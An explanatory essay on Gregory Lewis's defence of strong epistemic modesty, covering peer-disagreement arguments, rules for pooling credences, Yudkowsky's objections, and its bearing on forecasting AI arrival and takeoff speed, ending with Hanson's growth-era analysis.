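# Gregory Lewis's "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty" and its bearing on estimates of AI risk

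## What did Lewis argue, and how does the argument work?

Epistemic modesty is the practice of judging whether you are right partly by looking at who else has a view on the question and how reliable they are. Everyone does a little of this. If you believe the bins go out on Thursday, but see on Tuesday that every neighbour has put theirs out, you start to doubt your belief without checking a calendar. People disagree about how far to take this.

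Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues for an almost complete form of epistemic modesty. Lewis, who was then working on catastrophic biological risks, posted the essay on 29 October 2017 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI, was then publishing *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book that argues against modesty, and people have read the two together ever since. The essay gives no probabilities about AI. Its connection to AI risk comes from the comments on it and from later debates.

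Lewis defends strong modesty, a view about how to set your credence in a claim, meaning the probability you give it. He holds that on virtually every question, your credence should follow those of your epistemic peers (people as likely as you to be right about it) and your epistemic superiors (people more likely to be right). Your own conviction counts as one view among these, with no more weight than any single peer's.

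An inside view is a judgment someone reaches by reasoning about the details of the case. Lewis uses "outside view" in two senses. In the narrower sense, it is a judgment based on how similar cases turned out. The wider sense also covers judgments based on what other people believe. In his opening example, a mother plans to make easy money by betting that Google's shares will fall. Her child could object without assessing whether Google is overvalued. The child could say that people who day-trade tend not to make much, which is an outside view in the narrower sense, or that the whole family thinks the plan is a bad idea, which is an outside view only in the wider sense.

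### Two peers and a tree

Adam and Beatrice are looking at a tree. They are perfect peers, and they have argued until each knows every consideration that the other relies on. Adam's credence that the tree is an oak is still 0.8, and Beatrice's is still 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree except these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he settles on 0.6.

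Adam knows everything that Oliver knows. He finds the leaf shapes convincing and Beatrice does not, but since she is his peer, he is as likely to have misjudged the leaves as she is. His only possible reason to give a different answer from Oliver's is that the 0.8 is his own, which has no bearing on what kind of tree it is. So Adam should move to 0.6, and by the same reasoning so should Beatrice.

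Lewis asserts that Oliver's policy has the smaller expected error, and a short calculation confirms this. A credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it is not, so lower is better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver scores 0.16. If it is not, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver scores 0.36. In both cases Oliver's score is 0.04 lower than their average, which is the square of half the gap between their credences. Over ten thousand trees on which Adam and Beatrice do equally well overall, Oliver therefore does better than both, so splitting the difference is better than standing firm. The calculation does not show whether some other way of combining the two credences would be better still.

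The argument holds even if one person has a hidden bias. Suppose Adam's credence is 0.4 too high. Anyone who knows this can correct for it. If nobody knows, Beatrice would have done better to keep her own credence, but only by luck, because she had no more reason to suspect a bias in Adam than in herself.

Lewis argues that a credence summarizes everything its holder takes to bear on the question. Adam's 0.8 therefore already reflects the leaves he has seen, and averaging it with Beatrice's credence doesn't discard that evidence. If he moves up from the average of 0.6 to 0.7 because of the leaves, he counts them twice and ends where he would have by giving his own judgment three times the weight of Beatrice's. Oliver, who stays at 0.6, could make money in the long run by betting against him.

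### Superiors and the working rule

Where one person is the better judge, the meeting point moves towards that person, and if the difference is large enough, it moves nearly all the way. Lewis compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the atomic clock, you learn effectively nothing more about the time by looking at the sundial. The better judges Lewis mostly has in mind are able people who have spent years on a subject and published their views. Such a group usually exists for any subject that is not trivial.

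Lewis draws a working rule from this. A person should identify the plausible expert class for the question, the group whose opinion counts as expert opinion on it, and believe the answer its members converge on, or have little confidence in any answer if they don't converge. The rule applies however strong the person's own impression of the arguments may be.

The second half of the rule is harder to follow than the first. Many people will defer to a consensus, but when experts split, a well-read amateur tends to feel free to pick a side. Lewis gives the example of someone who has studied macroeconomics for some months and become a confident neo-Keynesian. An outsider who had surveyed the divided economists would hardly change their estimate on hearing that one more amateur had joined a camp, and the amateur should not change theirs either. Professional economists are in a similar position,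 because each of them has peers in the field unless they are the world's sole authority.

He is equally critical of arguments that seem decisive. In a poll he cites, 38 American economic experts split fairly evenly on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers, and leaned in favour of the increase overall. These experts all know the argument, taught in introductory economics, that a firm will dismiss workers whose legal minimum wage exceeds the value of their work, which leaves both sides worse off. The more likely reason they aren't convinced by it is that they also know things an introductory student does not.

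Lewis treats new evidence differently, because experts cannot have allowed for evidence they have never seen. He thinks the right credence is a forecast of what the experts would think once they had seen it, discounted because people tend to overrate their own discoveries. The natural test is to publish the evidence and see whether any experts change their minds. Strong modesty is therefore a little less passive than it first looks, since it lets a person reach a conclusion before the experts do, provided that person can predict that they will come to agree.

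### What averaging gains and what correlation takes away

Averaging helps more as the number of people grows beyond two. Lewis uses the example of guessing how many sweets are in a jar, where the average guess is usually closer to the truth than almost any single guess. Suppose the guesses are independent and scatter around the true number with standard deviation s, so that s is the typical error of one guess. The typical error of the average of n guesses is s divided by the square root of n, which is about a third of s for ten people and a tenth of s for a hundred.

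Two assumptions carry this result. The guesses must centre on the truth, and the guessers must err independently of one another. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same papers will not err independently. To see how much this matters, let r be the correlation between the errors of any two guessers. The variance of the sum of the guesses contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

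s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

The first term shrinks as the crowd grows. The second approaches rs² and stays there. It behaves like the variance of a mistake that everyone shares, and averaging cannot remove a shared mistake. The typical error, as a multiple of s, is then:

| Guessers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
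| No limit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

If the guessers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a hundred guesses has an error of about 0.55s, where s is the typical error of a single guess. With independent errors it would be 0.1s. The hundred correlated guessers are therefore only about as accurate as three independent ones, and adding a thousand more would reduce the error by almost nothing.

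This weakens the argument less than it may seem to. Even at 0.3, the average has little more than half the error of a single guess, so a lone dissenter should still expect to be less accurate than the consensus. But everyone should have less confidence in the consensus. Lewis does not give this formula, but he reasons in a similar way. He puts the probability of theism at only 0.1, even though most people believe that a god exists. One reason is that people do not come to religious belief independently, so he gives little weight to the number of believers. He goes no lower because some very able and well-informed people are religious.

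### The argument's place in philosophy

Lewis credits much of this to a debate among philosophers that was then about a decade old. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, coined the term "equal weight view" for the idea that you should give the conclusions of an adviser you count as a peer the same weight as your own. Elga argues that denying this leads to an absurdity. If our Adam could reasonably stand firm about every tree, then after a hundred disagreements he could conclude that he was the better judge because, by his own reckoning, Beatrice had made most of the mistakes. He could do this without finding out what kind of tree any of them was. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts from the fact that people have limited evidence and do not always respond to it well. He argues that being rational therefore includes taking account of one's own likely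 errors, and that a disagreement is a chance to do so.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga extends the equal weight view to epistemic superiors and inferiors, as Lewis does. But Elga denies that the view forces people to suspend judgment on nearly every interesting claim that their clever friends dispute. Lewis comes close to accepting that it does, at least where experts are split.

Thomas Kelly is the best-known opponent. He holds that it can be reasonable to keep your original credence in the face of a peer's disagreement, and he objects that the equal weight view throws evidence away. Suppose that what can be seen of the tree really does support a credence of 0.4. Then Beatrice has read the evidence correctly and Adam has misread it, yet the view sends both of them to 0.6, as if it made no difference which of them had reasoned well. Lewis can reply that Beatrice has no way of telling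 that she is the one who reasoned well, since Adam is just as convinced. But the reply does not quite meet Kelly, who is asking what a given body of evidence makes it reasonable to believe. Lewis is asking which policy leaves a person with the smallest error over many disagreements. He suspects as much himself: he takes Kelly's side to be defending a right to stand firm more than a claim that standing firm is more accurate. (He also admits that most epistemologists reject views like his, which raises the worry that a modest person should give up modesty.)

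A mathematical theorem seems to offer stronger support. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. Having a common prior means that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Even if they then learn different things, their credences in a claim must be equal if those credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This holds even if neither person reveals any evidence.

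Both conditions are demanding, because people bring different priors to most controversies and hardly any disagreement becomes common knowledge in Aumann's sense. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017), published a few days after Lewis's essay, independently reached very similar conclusions, and its simplest case also involves two equally able people who share a prior. Aumann proved that two such people must end up at the same credence, but his proof does not place that credence halfway between their original ones.

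Lewis illustrates this with an example from the programmer Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight, tells you how the first landed and tells another person how the second landed. Both coins landed heads, so you each report that the probability of two heads is 1/2. Anyone who had heard "tails" would have reported zero, so you can each infer from the other's report that the other coin landed heads too. Both of you can then be certain of two heads, whereas averaging your reports would have left you at 1/2.

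### Where plain averaging fails

The coins are an extreme case of a common situation. Two peers might both start at 0.5 on some question, then independently find evidence that moves each of them to 0.7. Averaging their credences gives 0.7. But each piece of evidence is strong enough on its own to turn even odds into odds of 7 to 3, so combining the two by multiplying gives odds of 49 to 9, a credence of about 0.84.

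Lewis concedes in his notes that straight averaging "doesn't quite work as a peer update rule". He offers a promissory note: some more precise account will turn up that has effectively the same results. A candidate already existed. Kenny Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, proposed a rule they call Upco, under which people multiply their odds. If two peers hold credences p and q, both should move to

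pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The rule gives the same answer as standard Bayesian updating when you think your peer's chance of reporting a credence q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. Swapping p and q also leaves the result unchanged, so the rule fits the idea behind the equal weight view as well as averaging does.

Easwaran and colleagues find several faults in averaging that multiplying the odds avoids. One is that the result depends on the order in which a person meets peers. Someone at 0.3 who averages first with a peer at 0.5 and then with a peer at 0.8 ends at 0.6, but meeting them in the reverse order leads to 0.525. Another fault appears in a case they take from Christensen. A doctor who is 0.97 confident in a dosage learns that an equally qualified colleague, who worked it out separately, is 0.96 confident. Averaging would make the doctor slightly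 less confident even though the colleague agrees, whereas multiplying the odds raises the doctor's confidence to more than 0.998.

Multiplication suits peers whose evidence is independent, but it can mislead peers who share evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying the odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, so any evidence you already have is counted twice. Two students who have read the same textbook and nothing else, and who both come away at 0.7, should stay at about 0.7. Adam and Beatrice are more like the students than the doctors, because they have told each other everything, so 0.6 is a fair answer for them. If they had both started at 0.5, looked at different parts of the tree and swapped only their numbers, multiplying would give about 0.73. Most real groups share some of their evidence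 but not all of it, and Easwaran and colleagues offer a modified rule for peers who share background knowledge.

Lewis is therefore only partly right that averaging gives effectively the same result as multiplying odds. Ten peers who each reach 0.7 on independent evidence should together be almost certain, but averaging their views still gives 0.7. This doesn't affect his main claim, because under either rule your own view counts as one among the rest. A later commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* argued that multiplying odds itself favours strong modesty, because the combined odds of many peers will usually outweigh your own.

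### Two credences

When modest people report credences they have already adjusted toward other people's, some opinions get counted more than once. Suppose that Beatrice follows Lewis's advice and moves from 0.4 to 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie's own assessment is 0.4, and he averages it with the 0.8 and 0.6 he hears from them to get 0.6. But the average of the three people's own assessments, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, is 0.53. Charlie's figure is higher because Beatrice's 0.6 already included Adam's opinion, which gives Adam half of the total weight and Beatrice a sixth. In a larger group, where people adjust to others who have already adjusted, a consensus can form around a view that few of its members would have reached alone.

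Lewis's remedy is for each person to keep two numbers. The first is their "credence by my lights", which comes from their own assessment of the arguments. The second is their credence all things considered, which also allows for what others think. The first is more useful to publish, because others can combine it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice, and the second is the one to act on. Beatrice should therefore tell Charlie 0.4 and bet at 0.6.

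Publishing only the second number can do a lot of harm. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one reader described a simulation in which people took turns guessing a cow's weight, each announcing a blend of their own observation and the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, although each person's own guess was usually most accurate at about 78 per cent deference. The results were unpublished and came from one simple model, but they illustrate how deference that improves an individual's guess can slow the group's progress towards the truth.

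Keeping two numbers also lets a modest person do original work. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues in public for his own account of macroeconomics but thinks that if he were dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy.

Lewis arrived at the distinction on his own, but others had drawn it before him. According to the EA Forum's entry *Independent impression*, it goes back to a comment that Rolf Nelson left on the blog Overcoming Bias in April 2008. Nelson complained that there was no good word for the beliefs people would have if they were not swayed by everyone else's. Hal Finney (2008) took up the complaint in *Naming beliefs* and noted that such beliefs are arguably the more helpful ones to know. Yudkowsky suggested the term "independent impression". A year later Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk urged readers of LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality,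 to keep "individual impressions" apart from "beliefs". Robin Hanson, an economist who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, asked whether something you looked up in an encyclopedia counts as your impression or your belief.

When Lewis's essay appeared, Claire Zabel commented that people already called his two credences "impressions" and "beliefs", and Lewis replied that he regretted not having seen the terms. The two are now usually called independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs. An independent impression may draw on other people's reasons, as far as you know them, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. Effective altruists have since made a norm of distinguishing the two. Aaron Gertler's draft for *EA Concepts* (2018) advises people to share their impressions before they update on one another's, since updating first can bias the discussion.

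Some people call the pair "inside view" and "outside view" instead, which causes confusion. As another commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* observed, you may hold a credence by your own lights because you have compared the case with similar past cases. That is outside-view reasoning in the narrower sense, and it doesn't involve deferring to anyone. A further comment proposed three levels: the output of your own model of the question, your judgment after allowing for past cases and the chance that the model is wrong, and your belief after also allowing for your peers' views. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses "all-things-considered" for forecasts that go beyond a model's output, which a forecaster can make without deferring to anyone.

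## Why did Yudkowsky reject modesty, and how strong are the objections?

"Inadequacy and Modesty", the opening chapter of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, was online by 28 October 2017, the day before Lewis posted his essay. The chapter that attacks modesty directly, the seventh of nine instalments, came later, shortly before the whole book was published on 16 November. Neither writer presents his text as a reply to the other.

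Yudkowsky and Lewis also meant different things by modesty. Yudkowsky had criticised modesty for years, and he uses the word for several attitudes. One is Hal Finney's policy of adopting the majority's opinion unless there are very good reasons not to. Another is the feeling that you cannot expect to do anything unusually well, since you may just be deluding yourself. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), loosely sums up his target as a reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. Lewis instead defers to peers and experts. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, encouraged Lewis to publish. His only worry was that readers might assume Yudkowsky was attacking only Lewis's strong version.

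### Why a whole field can be wrong

Yudkowsky begins with the economic idea of an efficient market. A $20 note on a quiet street is probably real and worth picking up. A $20 note that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people have walked past it. An apparent error in a share price is like the note in the station. Firms pay physicists large sums to find such errors, the physicists soon learn whether they were right, and anyone who finds an error can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price. Yudkowsky therefore defers completely to the market on how large companies' share prices will move relative to one another over the next few months.

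Few other institutions work like that. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he came to believe was creating far too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. Its governors received no bonus when the economy grew, so they had little personal reason to change course. An outsider who saw the mistake could not overrule them, and could not profit from it either, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. Given these incentives, Yudkowsky would not have been surprised to find the Bank competent, or very surprised to find it incompetent. So when economics bloggers with good track records criticised the Bank, and their reasoning seemed sound to him, he believed them.

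In 2013 the Bank of Japan, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP then grew by 2.3 per cent, after previously falling. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because other changes under a new government could also have contributed to the growth. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* said that Japan had not been doing so badly. From 1992 to 2007, output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 per cent a year, against 2.0 per cent in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6 per cent.

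Even if the Bank was wrong, the case hardly counts against modesty. Lewis pointed out that Yudkowsky had taken the argument from a recognised authority. Someone who couldn't follow the economics could have reached the same verdict by trusting economists with good records over a committee with poor incentives. A harder test would be a case in which Yudkowsky used his own knowledge of economics to disagree with all of them.

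In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why the blogger could plausibly be right. He writes that contrarianism can make sense where many of the experts may know that the critic is right but something prevents them from acting on it. In such cases, incentives lead an institution to act against its experts' beliefs. Lewis defers to those beliefs, so bad incentives threaten his rule only when they distort the beliefs as well.

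Yudkowsky's other main example is his attempt to treat his wife's severe seasonal depression. A standard lightbox had not relieved it, but a stay in sunny Chile had. He found no published study of much brighter indoor lighting, so he spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs and put them up at home. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second. Lewis dismisses this as a single case, but he has no reason to object to the experiment. Even a one-in-ten chance of relief would have been worth $600, and Lewis accepts that people may act as if an unorthodox idea were right in order to test it.

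Almost nobody worked on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI pursue safe goals, before 2015. Yudkowsky also asks whether he should have inferred from this that there was nothing useful to do. Lewis agrees that expertise can be missing where one would expect to find it. He notes that public health experts know a great deal about smoking and usually much less about nicotine. But he thinks there are often better-informed people in neighbouring fields, and that overtaking them takes a lot of work.

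### The argument from all the evidence

When Yudkowsky pressed a defender of modesty to state the view precisely, the defender compared each brain to a black box that produces opinions. People receive their boxes at random, so nobody may start by assuming that theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky replies that he never assumed this. He learned Bayes's rule, which tells a reasoner how far to change a belief in light of new evidence, and he read the research on common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them. He argues that these facts are evidence about his accuracy, and that probability theory requires a reasoner to use all the evidence. Someone who knows Bayes's rule should therefore ask how accurate people who know it tend to be, rather than how accurate people are in general.

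A modest person will object that any crackpot could tell a similar story. Yudkowsky thinks this worry is central to modesty, and he turns it into a principle he calls Rule M. The rule applies to a broad class of people, such as everyone who thinks they have an unusually good way of forming beliefs. Some of them trust the Bible, some the words of Mohammed and some Bayes's rule, and most think they are more reliable than the rest of the class. Under Rule M, each of them should assume the whole class's average error rate and ignore whatever sets their own group apart.

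Rule M has strange consequences for a superintelligent AI, which would belong to the class of agents who have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human. Every earlier member of that class was a deluded person, so under Rule M the AI should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient.

The rule also implies that you may well be asleep. Yudkowsky supposes that a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, so the rule would give you a one-in-three chance of dreaming now. But waking life has a steady, detailed quality that most people's dreams lack. If your current experience were a hundred times likelier in waking life than in a dream, the odds that you are awake would rise from 2:1 to 200:1. A dreamer may not notice that the detail is missing, but that gives someone who is awake no reason to ignore the detail.

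Yudkowsky's remaining example is belief in God. Most people are believers, so anyone who gives every black box equal weight should put the probability that God exists at perhaps 80 per cent. When Yudkowsky said this to the defender of black boxes, the defender replied, "Just no." But anyone who gives that answer is deciding for themselves when to disagree with the majority, and Yudkowsky asks why he may not do the same with the interpretations of quantum mechanics he rejects.

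### Do these examples count against Lewis?

Rule M forbids people to use detailed evidence about their own reliability, but Lewis wants them to use it. Since he weights people by their reliability, he could count Yudkowsky's training if there were signs that it worked. The only thing he forbids is giving an opinion extra weight because it is one's own. A superintelligent AI could solve problems that no patient could, and any observer could see that it was reliable. The dreamer is no problem for Lewis either, because Lewis sets aside trivial beliefs on which a person has no relevant peers to consult.

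Lewis's credence in theism is 0.1, far below the 80 per cent that Yudkowsky derives. He gives little weight to the number of believers, and he discounts the support from philosophers of religion because believers may be more likely to enter that field. Yudkowsky anticipates this kind of answer, arguing that if an atheist may defer to members of the US National Academy of Sciences, who mostly do not believe in God, then a theist may defer to a favourite priesthood. The objection applies to Lewis because his working rule is to find the experts on a question, yet here he discounts the people who study it for a living. He may well be right, but a believer could dispute his choice, and he cannot settle that dispute by deferring to the experts. He admits that such weighing begins to look like inside-view reasoning and leaves room to fudge the answer.

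Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the long-term effects of AI, raised the same difficulty in the comments on Lewis's essay. He argued that you need to know a lot to rank people as peers or superiors on a factual question, and that you often have to study the question itself. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which physicists disagree about. It holds that all the possible outcomes of a measurement really happen, each in its own branch of reality. Shulman found that some of its opponents add new physics that no experiment supports, while others decline to say whether the unseen branches are real. Scientists who took unseen things to be real, such as planets around other stars, have often turned out to be right. That record favours the many-worlds side, but you can only apply it once you know enough physics to see which side reasons in this way.

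Lewis offers a partial remedy, which he owes to the engineer Eric Drexler. You can work out for yourself which considerations bear on a question, then defer to experts on how much weight each deserves. Suppose astronomers say space travel is infeasible and the pioneers of rocketry disagree. Both groups accept the same figure for the acceleration needed but differ over whether a rocket can produce it, and astronomers are not experts on that. Someone who sees that the question is about rockets will defer to the rocketry pioneers. The remedy works, but it gives personal judgment a much larger role than one vote among many.

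John Halstead, another commenter, argued that a disagreement can itself show that someone is less reliable than you thought. He considers supervaluationism, a philosophical theory about vague words, extremely implausible, and he would trust its defenders less on that subject because he thinks their arguments for it are bad. Lewis replied that cranks reason like this when they conclude that mathematicians are fools. Halstead then said that if someone got an obvious question wrong, you would trust them less on the next question, and he asked why you shouldn't also trust them less on this one.

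Lewis answered that many other people usually agree with you about obvious truths, and that their agreement provides much of the evidence. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose you and another person answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each of you is right nine times in ten. When you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be wrong. But if a third equally reliable person independently agrees with you, the odds in your favour rise to 9 to 1.

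Yudkowsky defers to particular people too, when he has seen evidence that he should. He and his colleague Anna Salamon disagreed about how to teach people to disregard sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can no longer recover. Salamon wanted to improvise a lesson with volunteers, but Yudkowsky insisted on a careful script, which took two months to write and failed. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and has hesitated to disagree with her since. One reader objected that a modest person would have asked an experienced teacher instead of trusting either of them. Another wondered who the experts on teaching rationality were, since the psychologists who study biases say they know little about removing them.

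### How often should a contrarian expect to be right?

Lewis's standard response to people who think they have debunked the experts is to ask, "How are you better?" An economist may have a political bias, but an amateur may have the same bias and know less economics. Drug companies want favourable results, but these are easier to get when the drug works, so their research still tends somewhat towards the truth. And if one group of experts is hopeless, another group may still know more than you do.

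In his exchange with Bensinger, Lewis reduced the case for immodesty to two claims. Expert groups must be wrong fairly often in ways that a reasonable outsider could improve on, and outsiders must be able to identify those cases reliably. An invented example shows why both are necessary. If experts are wrong on 10 questions out of 100, a contrarian who studies their incentives might spot 8 of the 10 errors but also wrongly see errors in 18 of the 90 questions the experts got right. Only 8 of the contrarian's 26 challenges, or 31 per cent, would then be justified. For most of the challenges to be justified, the contrarian would have to spot the same 8 errors with fewer than 8 false alarms. Even when the experts are wrong, the contrarian's own answer may be wrong too.

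A commenter on LessWrong objected that Lewis reasons as if contrarians picked their questions at random, when they look for the questions on which a field is most likely to be wrong. The objection is fair, and the example allows for it: searching raises the chance that the experts are wrong from 10 to 31 per cent. Whether that increase is enough depends on how often the search gives false alarms. Yudkowsky himself warns careless readers of this danger in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*: "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

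Lewis thinks the best contrarians he knows of are "right more often than chance, but not right more often than not". He compares them to venture capitalists, who make many losing investments and a few big gains. When such a contrarian attacks a consensus, Lewis would lower his confidence in the consensus without adopting the contrarian's view.

### Should a modest person be modest about modesty?

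Most epistemologists reject views like Lewis's, so it seems that a modest person should give up modesty. Lewis suspects that they are not really disputing its accuracy, but he admits that this only partly answers the objection, because a modest person should also be modest about whether accuracy is all that matters. He adds that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. Bayesians have this problem if they assign a probability to Bayesianism. So do people who give their peers' views only some weight. They find that most people give peers less weight, adjust their rule, and must then apply the new rule to the same disagreement. They can escape the loop by giving peers no weight at all, but then they could learn nothing about collection day from their neighbours' bins. Lewis settles for being modest about everything except modesty, an exception he calls inelegant.

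Adam Elga defended a similar exception in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010). Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, explains that Elga drew on the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that it would be unreasonable to adopt a method of forming beliefs according to which a rival method is more accurate. Christensen doubts that the exception fits the reasons for being modest. Two philosophers picked at random are likely to disagree on about half of the 100 questions in a large survey of the profession, so any philosopher who is confident about most of them must claim to be very lucky or exceptionally talented. A philosopher who is certain of a theory of rational belief must make the same claim.

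Christensen considers another way out, in which a habitually modest student meets more advanced students who hold that rational people ignore evidence of their own fallibility. Her modesty leads her to think they are probably right. But she keeps deferring to others, because she expects to be less accurate if she stops, and she would rather be accurate than rational. Christensen concludes that this appeal to accuracy fails as a general defence of such people, though it might seem to suit Gregory Lewis, whose whole case rests on accuracy. Christensen thinks they don't need the defence anyway, because it can be rational to believe in a way that you take to be irrational.

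The self-defeat objection shows that Lewis is more confident in his theory than he should be by its own standard, but it gives no reason to think that deferring makes people less accurate about trees or minimum wages.

### The dispute over track records

Yudkowsky says he would pay serious attention to modesty if its advocates went on to outperform him and others. Lewis likewise asks those who reject modesty to show a record of beating the experts. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky and his circle had such a record, and that they had been right often enough for it to count as good evidence against modesty.

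Lewis thought the rationalists' record was evidence for modesty. He said experts were usually unimpressed by what rationalists had written about theism, free will, animal consciousness or quantum mechanics, even when they agreed with the conclusion. One reader replied that this did not match their experience of talking to physicists. Lewis credited the rationalists with "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". He conceded that the philosophical cases prove little, because experts would be unimpressed whether the rationalists were overconfident or were right and the field was in a bad state.

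Decision theory, the study of rational choice, came closer to a test because Yudkowsky had developed his own theory. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* recalled that the philosopher David Chalmers had sent Yudkowsky's paper to half a dozen leading decision theorists, none of whom were impressed. Lewis had heard similar complaints about its rigour, though he had not assessed the work himself. Bensinger recommended newer papers and argued that good ideas can take decades to spread from one field to another. Lewis doubted that the rationalists' general approach to philosophy was new. The logical positivists had tried something similar about a century earlier, and philosophers had found faults in it.

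Pablo Stafforini, an effective altruist who sided with Lewis, quoted Yudkowsky's own description of his betting record, "amazing bet-losing capability", and contrasted him with the economist Bryan Caplan, who almost always backed the consensus and had won all his bets. Yudkowsky also reports some of his failures in the book. He had endorsed Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity, and he lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve on certain measures faster than Yudkowsky expected.

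Stafforini also quoted an earlier remark by Shulman that Yudkowsky's approach had repeatedly led him astray, with fewer successes. Shulman then explained that he did think Yudkowsky had had striking successes, but that Yudkowsky overestimated how often institutions fail and should check more carefully for good reasons behind what they do. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done this work on many-worlds, but Shulman had seen nothing like it on nutrition.

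Part of the dispute was about which mistake people make more often. Bensinger thought Lewis worried mainly about overconfidence, and Yudkowsky about people who overcorrect for it. A later commenter cited a review that found 45 experiments in which people underused information from others and only four in which they overused it. This supports Lewis's concern about people in general, but Yudkowsky was writing about friends who had already taken warnings about overconfidence to heart.

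Lewis relays Stafforini's idea for testing individual contrarian arguments. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. If the expert's opinion moves significantly towards it, the sceptic pays the fee; otherwise the contrarian does. Yudkowsky could object that the test relies on experts to recognise good arguments, which he thinks they sometimes fail to do.

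## Can past cases show when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will develop?

A forecaster can ask how similar cases turned out instead of asking whose judgment to trust. This is the outside view in its narrower sense. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the terms "inside view" and "outside view", and Kahneman describes the project that led him to them in *Beware the 'inside view'*.

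In the 1970s Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down how long they would need to finish a draft. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had done from the same point. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox already knew this when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on, and the book took eight years.

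Fox's answer described a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. Kahneman recommends starting from how past cases in the class turned out, then adjusting for the details of the new case. To guess the height of a woman in New York, you would start from the average for women there, then raise your guess if you learned that her son is the starting centre of his school's basketball team.

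Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, and one project could not show that the method works in general. Yudkowsky, who accepts the method for everyday plans, cites better evidence in *Inadequate Equilibria*. Students who expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When researchers asked them when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

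The students could do this because they had written many essays and knew how each had gone. Nobody has yet seen AI overtake people at almost everything, so a forecaster must decide which other events are similar enough to learn from.

### Hanson's economic eras

The economist Robin Hanson used the great accelerations in economic growth as his past cases. He and Yudkowsky argued about them on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a live debate from 2011. They disagreed about the speed of takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI), and above all about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

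Hanson had laid out his figures earlier that year in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He used population to measure growth in the foraging era, and economic output for the most recent one:

| Economy | Time to double | Growth compared with the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times as fast | 7 |
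| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times as fast | 10 by 2008 |

Each change took much less time than the old economy had needed to double. If every era has a similar number of doublings, another change was already due. Hanson wrote that if the next change resembled the last two, the world economy would come to double every week to month. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by his own factors of 250 and 60 gives a slower result, about three weeks to three months. Even so, on this outside view, growth would accelerate far more than anyone alive has seen.

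Hanson thought the most likely cause was a machine that could do most human mental work. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and factories could make these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children. He expected the first ones to be emulations, which are computer models made from scans of human brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence could transform the world, and that it would probably arrive within a century. But Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's figure was above 10 per cent.

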